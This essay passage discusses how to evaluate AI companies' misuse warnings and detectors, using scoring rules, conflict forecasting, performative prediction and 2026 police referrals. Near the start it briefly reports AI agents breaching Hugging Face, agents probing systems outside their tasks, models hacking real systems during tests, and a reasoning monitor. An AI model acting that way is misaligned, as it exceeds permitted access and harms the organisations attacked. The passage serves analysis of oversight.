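The signals were also spread among several people. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not understand the message board's significance, although another team had seen an agent using it in May. An evaluator who treats OpenAI as one forecaster would miss this gap. A log of who received each signal and what they concluded would show whether the company lacked a warning or failed to pass one on.

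An outside review could have counted the dismissed alerts, but Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked the research groups METR and Redwood Research to examine only July 7 to 13. That period starts after the first three signals.

OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of the reasoning that models write out as they work. It says the current monitor would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. This test is retrospective, and OpenAI used what it learned during the investigation to make its monitoring better at catching exactly the behavior seen in the incident. To judge the monitor, outsiders would also need to know how many alerts it raises in an ordinary month, as with the new referral rule after Tumbler Ridge.

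The new procedure could provide that number. Staff now receive the most severe alerts at any hour and are expected to pause the flagged activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI records every such alert, every pause and what investigators later find, it will have a total number of severe alerts to compare the next incident against.

### Registering warnings in advance

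OpenAI also warned in August that many other models, including open-source ones, "will soon reach comparable capabilities". In its technical report, it predicted that attackers will deliberately use groups of AI agents against organizations, and called this a "credible near-term threat". Both warnings are plausible, but neither has a deadline or a probability.

To make it testable, the first could be stated as a 70% chance that, by June 30, 2027, a model with freely downloadable weights will solve at least half of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking evaluation that the agents were taking. The second could be stated as a 50% chance that, by the end of 2027, a national cybersecurity agency will publicly attribute a successful break-in to AI agents working together for a criminal group. These figures are only illustrations. A company that doesn't want to give attackers ideas could deposit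 its list with an outside organization and publish it after the deadline.

Suppose a company registers 20 such warnings in January. It gives five of them a 40% chance of coming true within the year and the other 15 a 4% chance. About one in ten warnings on its earlier lists came true, so the reference forecast is 10% for every warning. By December, three have come true, two from the first five and one from the other 15.

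With the log score, a proper score, the company gains 1.39 nats over the reference for each hit in the top group and loses 0.41 for each of that group's three failures. It loses 0.92 for the hit it thought unlikely and gains 0.06 for each of the other 14 items. The total gain is about 1.5 nats, so the company gave this set of results nearly five times the probability that the reference did.

This result is promising but fragile. If one of the two hits in the top group had been in the other group, the company would have lost 1.2 nats. Telling skill from luck would take several years of lists, or lists from several companies.

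The score also covers only the harms that the company thought of. Someone else should record the new kinds of harm that appear during the year and check how many were on the company's list. The list should have a fixed length, or the company could improve its recall just by listing more harms.

The company could use AI to produce a stronger reference forecast. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, and that general-purpose models are only about six months behind specialized ones. A team of expert human forecasters used to take weeks and cost thousands of dollars, but an evaluator can now have an AI forecaster give a probability for every item on the day the list is registered. A threat team that sees private user data ought to do better than a forecaster without it. However, many warnings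 about new harms are less traditional questions, and Alexander adds that researchers still need to learn how far AI forecasters' success carries over to such questions.

### Lessons from conflict forecasting

The closest tested parallel to such warnings is war forecasting. Like new AI harms, outbreaks of fighting in peaceful places are rare, damaging and hard to foresee. The VIEWS project (Violence & Impacts Early-Warning System) has run two public competitions.

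Entrants in the first VIEWS competition forecast how the number of deaths from fighting in Africa would change between October 2020 and March 2021. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the models scored worse on common metrics than a rule that always predicted no change. Even sophisticated models tended to miss outbreaks of fighting in previously peaceful places. The six-month period also provided little evidence for judging the models, since events in Ethiopia, Mali and Mozambique dominated the results.

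For the second competition, 13 teams submitted 24 entries. They had data up to April 2024 and until June 23 to forecast the 12 months starting in July. The organizers published the forecasts beforehand and appointed an independent scoring committee. They also asked for forecasts of each year from 2018 to 2023, using only earlier data, because a single year would have been too short.

The organizers encouraged entrants to give a range of possible death tolls and the probability of each, but they also accepted single numbers, which they turned into ranges with a standard formula. Hegre and colleagues explain that a single number is least useful where people most need a warning. In a tense but peaceful country, the most likely number of deaths next month is zero. An average isn't much better, because an average of 1.2 deaths could mean steady, low-level violence or a 1% chance that 120 people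 die. Warnings about AI have the same problem, since almost any new harm will most likely not happen this year.

The organizers also scored several simple rules on the earlier years. The table shows their main score for countries, where lower is better. The score for a forecast of zero everywhere is the average number of deaths per country per month.

| Year | Zero deaths everywhere | Repeat the latest month available | Use the past 12 months as the range |
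| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2018 | 24 | 20 | 14 |
| 2019 | 23 | 9 | 9 |
| 2020 | 32 | 24 | 21 |
| 2021 | 87 | 86 | 77 |
| 2022 | 121 | 131 | 124 |
| 2023 | 54 | 679 | 50 |

The rule that repeated the latest month did well in quiet years but very badly in 2023. It predicted that the death tolls of October 2022 would continue throughout 2023. That October was probably among the deadliest months of the war in Ethiopia's Tigray region, which ended with a peace agreement in November 2022. Beating this rule in 2023 would have been very little evidence of foresight, since a forecast of zero deaths worldwide beat it by a factor of 12. On a version of the log score, however, the rule beat the zero-deaths forecast even in 2023, because that score limits the effect of any single very large error.

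Using the past 12 months as the range was the strongest simple rule overall. The organizers added it after the competition had started, so they did not use it to rank the entries. They noted that one team had entered a model based on the same idea from the beginning.

More complex models can beat rules based on past conflict, but not by much on the usual scores. In *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees*, Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues (2025) describe one team's entries for small areas of Africa and the Middle East, which consistently beat such rules for up to a year ahead, but only marginally in absolute terms. Violence occurs in fewer than 0.4% of the area-months, so nearly any forecast scores well on the peaceful ones. Their simulation suggests that the small differences reflect real improvements. They add that current systems are much better at finding the places at risk than at predicting when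 fighting will start.

*The geometry of conflict* (2026) compares a VIEWS forecast map for the border between Kenya and Somalia with what happened in the first half of 2023. The map closely resembled the previous year's violence, slightly blurred at the edges. It showed 19 areas with more than seven deaths, while a rival model predicted eight such areas and there were actually seven. This comparison covers one region and may not be typical.

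Whether VIEWS beats a no-change rule also depends on the measure. *Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) found that VIEWS and a newer neural network both beat the rule by a wide margin on most measures, but the rule remained competitive on the Brier score. The network used only the pattern of past conflict, yet it outperformed VIEWS on the main measure.

These forecasters have monthly records going back to 1990, and they still struggle to predict first outbreaks. People who warn of new AI harms have far less data, so a few correct warnings should not convince anyone that they can do better.

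### When the past is a poor guide

A rule based on the past can also be badly wrong, as forecasts of AI progress show. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with earlier forecasts, including his own. The public and superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

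Some of the errors were very large. In December 2024, the median forecast among over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. He had also forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

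Todd says that progress had sped up in 2024 and that in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether it would stay fast or return to its earlier pace. He often forecast something halfway between, but progress stayed fast. He also says he had not fully appreciated that steady progress can mean repeated doubling. If a score has gone from 2% to 4% to 8% in successive years, the forecast for the next year is 8% under a no-change rule, 12% on a straight line and 16% if the doubling continues.

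Todd finds that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected AI to have little effect on GDP and employment by now. So assuming almost no change was the better way to predict AI's effects on the whole economy, even though assuming a fast trend was the better way to predict what AI could do.

Extending a capability trend is not enough to forecast harm, because attackers need a reason to use a capable model and a way to reach victims. OpenAI found that some AI-generated posts in influence campaigns received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none. The popularity of the accounts that posted them seemed to matter more than the use of AI.

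Todd's results also provide less evidence than they would if the forecasts were independent. Mathematics scores, programming scores and company revenue all depend on how fast AI improves, so one surprise about the pace can make every forecast too low. The misses show that forecasters underestimated AI in this period, but not that they usually do.

A different selection of forecasts gives the opposite impression. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) collects the "loudest" public predictions. Of the five that had reached their deadlines by mid-August, only the prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The other four were too optimistic, including the claims that radiologists would be obsolete by 2021 and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Loud predictions are probably bolder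 than average, so this tally is weak evidence about forecasters in general. Finding out whether forecasters more often overestimate or underestimate AI would require a complete list of predictions, registered in advance.

### Choosing a fair reference

Even an event that has never happened can have a reference forecast. A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, starts from the assumption that every possible rate is equally likely. If nothing has happened in *n* months, then

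chance of at least one event in the next *m* months = *m* / (*n* + *m* + 1)

Suppose someone had used this method to forecast the first break-in by AI agents acting on their own. Counting only the previous three years, when AI agents were starting to become capable, would give a chance of 12/49, or 24%, for the next year. Counting 50 years of computer networks would give 12/613, or 2%. The set of past cases counted is called the *reference class*, and here changing it changes the answer twelvefold.

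The shorter period seems fairer in this case, since no software of the 1990s could have done what the agents did. But someone could keep shortening the period until the forecast gave whatever figure they wanted, so the evaluator should choose it beforehand and state the reason.

Agents break minor rules during tests much more often than they attack another company. A laboratory could count the minor cases each month and use the trend to forecast serious ones, much as seismologists estimate the rate of great earthquakes from small ones. After the breach, OpenAI found that agents had increasingly probed systems outside their tasks during one training run that contributed to the main model behind it. Nobody yet knows how reliably such a rise leads to a serious incident.

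Once a new kind of harm has occurred, forecasters can start to estimate its base rate. Axios notes that in the following weeks Anthropic and Meta both said their models had also hacked real systems during tests. A warning in 2027 that another company's agents will do the same should therefore get much less credit than a similar warning in 2025.

When nobody knows whether a fast trend will last, the evaluator can register several reference forecasts. Suppose the recent trend implies a 60% chance that a certain harm will occur by the end of next year, the long-term trend implies 20%, and a no-change rule implies 2%. Their average is about 27%. If a forecaster says 70% and the harm occurs, her log score is about 0.9 nats better than the average's but only 0.15 better than the recent trend's. Most of her gain over the average came from correctly expecting the recent trend to continue, and she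 added little beyond that.

How much credit the forecaster deserves depends on what people could reasonably have known when she made the forecast. In early 2025 anyone could have extended the recent trend in AI progress, but few were willing to rely on it. An evaluator who chose that trend as the only baseline today, knowing that it continued, would give no credit to people who trusted it at the time. With a no-change baseline, anyone who had expected progress to continue at all would seem to have had great foresight.

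## Testing when people react to the alarm

Seismologists can compare a forecast with what happened afterwards because a fault doesn't react to forecasts. But an AI company that raises an alarm may refuse a request, ban an account or call the police, and any of these can change what the user does next. Users who want to avoid alarms also learn what sets them off.

### How a good response spoils the score

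Suppose 60 users of a service would attack someone this year if nobody stepped in. The company reports 100 users to the police, including 20 of the 60, so its true recall is 33% and its true precision is 20%. If an evaluator counts only completed attacks, both figures will fall with each of those 20 attacks that the police prevent.

| Share of the 20 whom police stop | Attacks by reported users | All attacks | Apparent precision | Apparent recall |
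| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 60 | 20% | 33% |
| Half | 10 | 50 | 10% | 20% |
| Three quarters | 5 | 45 | 5% | 11% |
| All | 0 | 40 | 0% | 0% |

The detector is equally good in every row. If the police stop everyone they hear about, each correct alarm looks like a false one.

The company could make the opposite mistake and count every reported user who never attacked anyone as a prevented attack. It would then claim between 80 and 100 successes, although at most 20 are real, and no outcome could count against it.

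Bans can also hide what a person does next, because someone who loses an account may go on planning with another company's chatbot. The first company sees no further trouble, so it may never learn that it should have called the police. The Tumbler Ridge killer's second account went unnoticed until the police released her name, even though it was on the same service as her first.

### Predictions that change their own outcomes

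Economists worried about this long before computer scientists did. Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, argued that an authoritative economic forecast would cause economic activity that changed the outcome it predicted. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a review of the subject, gives traffic as an everyday example. Drivers who hear that a jam is forecast take another road, so the jam may never form.

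In 2020 Juan Perdomo and colleagues developed a general theory of *performative prediction* in machine learning, where a prediction influences what it predicts. They defined *performative risk* as a model's average error on the data that arise once people are using it. Developers normally train and test a model on data that they assume would look the same whether or not anyone used the model. Evasion also fits the theory. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) includes attacks in which someone changes an input as little as possible to get a different result.

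When people act on a prediction, there may be no correct number to state. Suppose a user has a 30% chance of attacking someone if left alone, and the police visit anyone whose stated risk is 10% or more. A visit cuts the risk to 5%. If the company states 30%, the police visit and the risk falls to 5%. If it states 5%, nobody visits and the risk stays at 30%.

Three scholars who answered Morgenstern showed that a correct forecast exists as long as the outcome changes smoothly with the prediction. For example, if a 30% risk fell by half a percentage point for every point of forecast risk, a forecast of 20% would be right, because 30 − 0.5 × 20 = 20. The police example does not meet this condition because the response starts abruptly at 10%.

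Perdomo (2025) proves in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that accurate prediction is always possible, no matter how the predictions affect the data, but adds that the accurate predictions are often undesirable. For example, the company could state a risk slightly above 10% for four in five such users and slightly below 10% for the rest, chosen at random. On average 10% of them would attack (0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30%), so the average forecast would be right, but the police would never visit a fifth of these dangerous people.

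Accuracy is the wrong goal for a misuse detector when people act on its alarms. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates the need for accuracy from the wish to steer events, as when doctors predict an illness in order to prevent it. An evaluator needs to measure both how likely the user was to do harm if nobody acted and how much the response reduced that risk. The first measures foresight and the second measures the value of acting, and a company could do well on either one without the other. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats deploying a predictive model as an intervention, in the medical researcher's sense. The usual way to measure an intervention's effect is to compare people who received it with similar people who didn't.

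### Feedback loops in policing data

Predictions can also change the records that evaluators use to check them. Suppose two neighborhoods each have 100 drug offenses a month. Residents report about ten in each, and officers discover another 20 wherever they patrol. One month the north happens to have 11 reports and the south ten, so forecasting software sends the patrol north. The north then records about 30 offenses and the south ten. These records seem to strongly support sending the patrol north again, although crime is the same in both places.

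Drug offenses are prone to this loop because hardly anyone reports them. Burglary is less prone to it. The Portland forecasting contest partly avoided the loop by scoring forecasts against calls to the police.

AI companies can create the same loop. If reviewers read the conversations of previously warned users more closely, they will find more violations, and a classifier trained on their findings will flag such users even more often. If the company reviews a random sample of accounts with equal care, it gets data that its earlier flags did not shape.

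### The referrals of 2026

In 2026, news outlets covered several users whom AI companies had reported to the police. These cases show that an evaluator learns little once the police have stepped in.

OpenAI reported a man in Florida to the FBI. According to *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), an article on a South Korean news site, he told ChatGPT in March that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He described waiting for her in a parking lot and claimed to have bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun. His lawyer later said he owned no guns.

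IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a USA Today article, adds that in May federal agents gave the local sheriff's office two months of his messages to ChatGPT. The file left out ChatGPT's replies. An officer who read it saw signs of rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting. When the police checked on the woman, she told them he had been harassing her by phone, text and social media since the breakup, and she had saved screenshots.

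The man pleaded guilty in August to three offenses. CNN Chile's *Condenan a hombre que planeó con ChatGPT el asesinato de su exnovia* describes them as threats of death or injury, cyberstalking that amounted to a credible threat, and misuse of a communications device. He got eight years of probation and two years of electronic monitoring. Under the deal he avoided prison, and the court withheld a formal finding of guilt, which kept a felony conviction off his record.

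His plea is good evidence that he threatened and stalked her, but much weaker evidence that he would have killed her. A person can be guilty of making a threat without intending to carry it out, and someone who faces up to 25 years in prison has a strong reason to accept probation. The deadline he had set himself passed without an attack at least a month before his arrest. That counts slightly against the prediction of murder, though by May he was also threatening her family. OpenAI succeeded in detecting a serious crime that was already under way, rather than predicting a future one.

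OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, has an AI-generated summary stating that OpenAI's intervention "plausibly prevented harm". That is plausible, but using a count of such entries to measure how well detectors work means relying on guesses about what would have happened without the intervention.

Three of Anthropic's reports are even harder to score. *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026) relays a local newspaper's account of a Claude user in San Francisco who claimed in August to have bought an AR-15 rifle and named Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. The user wrote on a Friday afternoon, and Anthropic banned him and told the police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday. He said he had been joking, and by September 4 nobody had arrested or charged him. An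 Anthropic spokesperson called this "our safeguards process working as intended", which may be true whether or not the man was dangerous.

In late September a woman in Florida told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office, and a day later that she had a new gun. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's automated monitoring passed the messages to human reviewers, who told the police. Deputies arrested her, and prosecutors charged her with a felony that covers written threats of a mass shooting. According to the sheriff, she said she uses AI like a "diary". A court can decide whether her messages broke that law without deciding whether she would have carried out a shooting.

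The third user, a man in South Korea, threatened to blow up Anthropic's headquarters after Claude's answers annoyed him. Anthropic told the FBI, which told the Korean police. New Vision's *Police raid South Korean man's home over threat to Claude AI chatbot* (2026) reports that officers searched his home for explosives, with a tactical unit reportedly on hand, found nothing hazardous and closed the case. He had apparently been joking. The alarm was probably false, though the search shows only that he had no explosives at home that day. 环球时报's *韩国男子与Claude聊天扬言炸Anthropic公司，惊动FBI* (2026) dates his message to November 24 and the police visit to December 2, so he had eight days to act before the police came and did not.

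These four people are not a fair sample of everyone the companies report, because journalists mostly hear about referrals that end in an arrest or a raid. OpenAI alone made over 200 referrals in one quarter.

Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*, contrasts the Florida woman's case with Tumbler Ridge, where OpenAI's staff knew about the killer's conversations months beforehand. Wilkins thinks Anthropic is at least trying to avoid a repeat. Tumbler Ridge has the clearer outcome for an evaluator because OpenAI did not call the police. When someone intervenes, an evaluator can't see what the flagged person would have done if left alone.

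### What a company can test without ignoring a threat

No company should ignore a credible threat to test its detector. For most other alarms, it has better options than acting on every one and never learning whether the detector was right.

In a *shadow deployment*, the detector's flags only go into a log, so no response to them changes the outcome. This is acceptable for a new detector if the company's existing safeguards keep running, because users are no less safe than before. But the log may contain a threat that those safeguards missed, so someone on duty should read the most serious flags promptly and act on any real danger. The evaluator should mark those cases as interrupted. People also have no reason to evade a detector that only writes to a log, so its recall may fall once the company starts using it. The company can check this by measuring recall every month after launch.

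For minor responses, the company can choose at random which accounts receive them. Suppose 10,000 accounts have similar fraud scores, but staff have time for identity checks on only 5,000, which they pick by lottery. Over the next month, 200 of the unchecked accounts (4%) are used for fraud, compared with 125 of the checked ones (2.5%).

The flags' precision was 4%, measured in the unchecked group, where nobody acted on them. The difference between the checked and unchecked groups shows that the checks prevented about 75 frauds. Without the lottery, the company would probably have checked the accounts that worried staff most. Those accounts would have been riskier to begin with, so the checks might have seemed useless or even harmful.

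People defrauded by the unchecked accounts never agreed to take part. The lottery is easiest to defend when the company couldn't have checked everyone anyway, and the company can limit the damage by capping how many messages the unchecked accounts send. It should not use a lottery for cases involving threats of violence, child abuse or suicide. Researchers can still compare ways of helping in such cases, as the Vanderbilt trial did with two ways of showing doctors a suicide alert.

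Another method, called *regression discontinuity*, uses the threshold the company already has. If the company bans every account that scores 70 or more, accounts at 69 and 70 are probably much alike, and a sudden difference in what they do afterwards is probably due to the ban. This is the easiest of these methods to justify because it doesn't change how the company treats anyone.

But this method applies only to borderline cases, and it fails if reviewers raise a score of 69 to 70 because the case worries them. If 60 of 1,000 users just below the line commit fraud, but only five of 1,000 just above it are seen committing it, the ban may have prevented 55 frauds or moved them to other services, where they go unseen. A company with a few hundred police referrals a quarter would also have only a handful near the line, far too few to compare murder rates.

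To find missed cases and avoid verification bias, reviewers have to read conversations that nobody flagged, mixed with flagged ones, without knowing which are which. This intrudes on the privacy of people nobody suspects. On a service with 500 million users, a sample of 10,000 gives each user a one in 50,000 chance that a stranger reads one of their conversations. That seems tolerable if the company removes names first, limits who can read the sample and deletes it afterwards, but users should know that it happens. A reviewer who finds a credible threat has to stop the blind test for that case and report it. If the detector had already checked the conversation and not flagged it, the evaluator can still count it as a miss.

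Some outcomes take years to appear, and checking every user against criminal records would be surveillance on a huge scale, even if only to test a detector. An evaluator can avoid most of this surveillance by starting from the attacks. Courts would supply a list of people convicted of serious violence, and an independent body would ask the company only whether each person had an account and whether the detector had flagged it. Together with the number of flags and the reference rule's predictions, these answers are enough to calculate recall and weighted coverage without following the harmless users.

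The list would still leave out the attacks that police prevented. Suppose it contains 69 attackers, and the company had reported 12 of them, along with 30 other people who never attacked anyone. If none of those 30 would have attacked without intervention, recall was 12 out of 69, or 17%. If all of them would have, it was 42 out of 99, or 42%. This wide range reflects real uncertainty, which better evidence about the 30 would reduce.

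Some of that evidence can be collected without delaying anyone's rescue. Investigators can establish what a person had done before investigators arrived, such as buying a weapon or following the victim. A panel that doesn't know who raised the alarm could rate how far each plan had gone. These ratings would measure preparation rather than what the person would have done. The panel would also have to rate some people the company did not report, for comparison, because almost anyone looks more suspicious after a search.

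Delays before police respond, such as the eight days in South Korea, also help. An evaluator can compare how many reported users attack someone during these delays with how many the alarm implied. Nobody should lengthen a delay for this purpose, and with so few attacks, an evaluator would learn little about alarms that predict harm months ahead.

### Privacy and power

Better testing does not settle whether a company should watch people in this way. In the *Prospect*, reporter Daniel Boguslaw accuses Anthropic of "pre-crime" policing without due process and worries that its security staff also track activists and protests. He notes that Anthropic refused to show the San Francisco police the messages, citing company policy. The refusal may have protected the man's privacy, but it left the police with little beyond the company's own account.

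Boguslaw also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic's security staff had already been tracking several of the people behind incidents that went to the police. Without knowing how many people the staff were tracking in total, we can't tell whether this shows foresight or only that the list was long.

Brinsa makes a related complaint that Anthropic doesn't state in its policies what threshold it applies or what happens to the conversations that fall below it. An evaluator needs those conversations as a comparison group.

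A test can also become an excuse for more monitoring, since each outcome the evaluator wants to check gives the company a reason to keep somebody's data for longer. The company should therefore decide beforehand which data to keep for the test and when to delete them. No one should give police a user's name just to obtain an outcome for the test.

### A forward trial

A company could combine these methods in a trial whose rules come mostly from CSEP, the project that tests earthquake forecasts. The steps below use fraud as the main example.

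1. The company and an outside scorer write down the target event, the population, the time window and the source of truth. For fraud, the target might be an account that helps to deceive a victim out of money within 90 days of the flag, as judged by reviewers who see complaints and conversations but no flags.
2. They choose a reference rule, such as flagging the accounts with the most recent warnings, and set it to flag as many accounts as the detector does. They also choose one main score and decide how to group linked accounts.
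3. They list the alarms that staff will always act on, including every credible threat of violence, and the minor responses that they will assign by lot. An ethics board with outside members approves both lists and can stop the trial.
4. The company freezes the detector and the rule. It can protect users with newer versions in the meantime, as long as the frozen ones keep running silently.
5. Each day, before anyone acts, a program saves both sets of flags to a sealed file. It publishes the time and a *cryptographic hash*, a short code computed from the file that would no longer match if someone altered a single flag. This proves when the company made its predictions without revealing whom it flagged.
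6. Staff log every refusal, ban and police report, with the time, so that the scorer can separate undisturbed outcomes from interrupted ones.
7. The scorer works inside the company's systems, under a confidentiality agreement, and draws the samples for blind review. The company doesn't see the running score.
8. The trial ends on a date, or after a number of target events, that they fixed at the start.
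9. The scorer publishes the result whatever it is, including failures, interrupted cases and any departures from the plan. A public notice at the start ensures that people will notice if no result appears.

The eighth step matters because a detector no better than the rule would pass roughly 13% of the time if the company checked the results five times at equal intervals and stopped as soon as they looked significant at the 5% level.

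Steps five and seven don't require much new technology, and the outside researchers OpenAI has agreed to host could probably do the scoring. Getting a company to promise to publish the results even if its detector fails is the hard part. It would be embarrassing for the company if its detector did worse than a list of recent warnings, and that result could cost it money in a lawsuit.

### How many events a trial needs

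Suppose the reference rule implies that alarms covering this many accounts should catch 10% of target events, and the detector really catches 20%. The trial needs enough events to tell the two apart. *Power* is the chance that a trial detects an advantage that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If *p* is the expected share and *q* the detector's true share, a standard approximation for a one-sided test at the 5% level is

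events needed = ((1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)) + 0.842 × √(*q*(1 − *q*))) / (*q* − *p*))²

With *p* = 0.1 and *q* = 0.2, this gives (0.830 / 0.1)², or about 69 events. Because hits come in whole numbers, an exact calculation gives 78. With 69 events, the detector would need at least 12 hits, which it would get 75% of the time.

A trial needs far more events to detect a small advantage than a large one. The same formula gives about 250 events if the detector catches 15%, but only about 20 if it catches 30%. The formula assumes the events are independent. If fraudulent accounts come in rings of four that the detector catches or misses together, the trial needs about 69 rings, or 276 accounts.

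Rare attacks are hard to test this way. A company that could connect five serious attacks a year with its users would need almost 14 years to collect 69, and it would replace the detector many times before then. In a one-year trial with five attacks, a detector would have to catch at least three for the result to be statistically significant. One that catches 20% of attacks on average would catch that many only 6% of the time.

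It would take fewer attacks to identify a very good detector. If a detector caught half of all attacks when the rule implied 10%, eight attacks would usually be enough, because three hits would be significant and it would get at least three 86% of the time. Companies could also pool their results. Ten companies with five attacks each a year would reach 69 attacks in about 17 months, although the pooled result would describe the detectors as a group and could hide one that doesn't work. Until enough attacks have been recorded, a company can't honestly claim to have shown modest skill at predicting them, and a few misses don't show that it lacks that skill.

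Fraud is much easier to test. If a platform has 2,000 fraudulent accounts a month in rings of about 20, it has 100 independent events a month. It could reach 69 in three weeks, then wait the 90 days for complaints to arrive. Evaluators have to count schemes, not victims. *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (Sophia, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that a single dating scam aimed at Indonesian men probably defrauded hundreds of people a month. Those victims count as one event, because a detector that found the network would have found the source of all of them.

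Passing the fraud trial would show that a company can seal its flags, let an outsider score them and publish the result. Violence has different signs and is committed by far fewer people, so the trial would not show that the company can predict it. The company could then keep running the same procedure for violence over the years it takes for events to accumulate.
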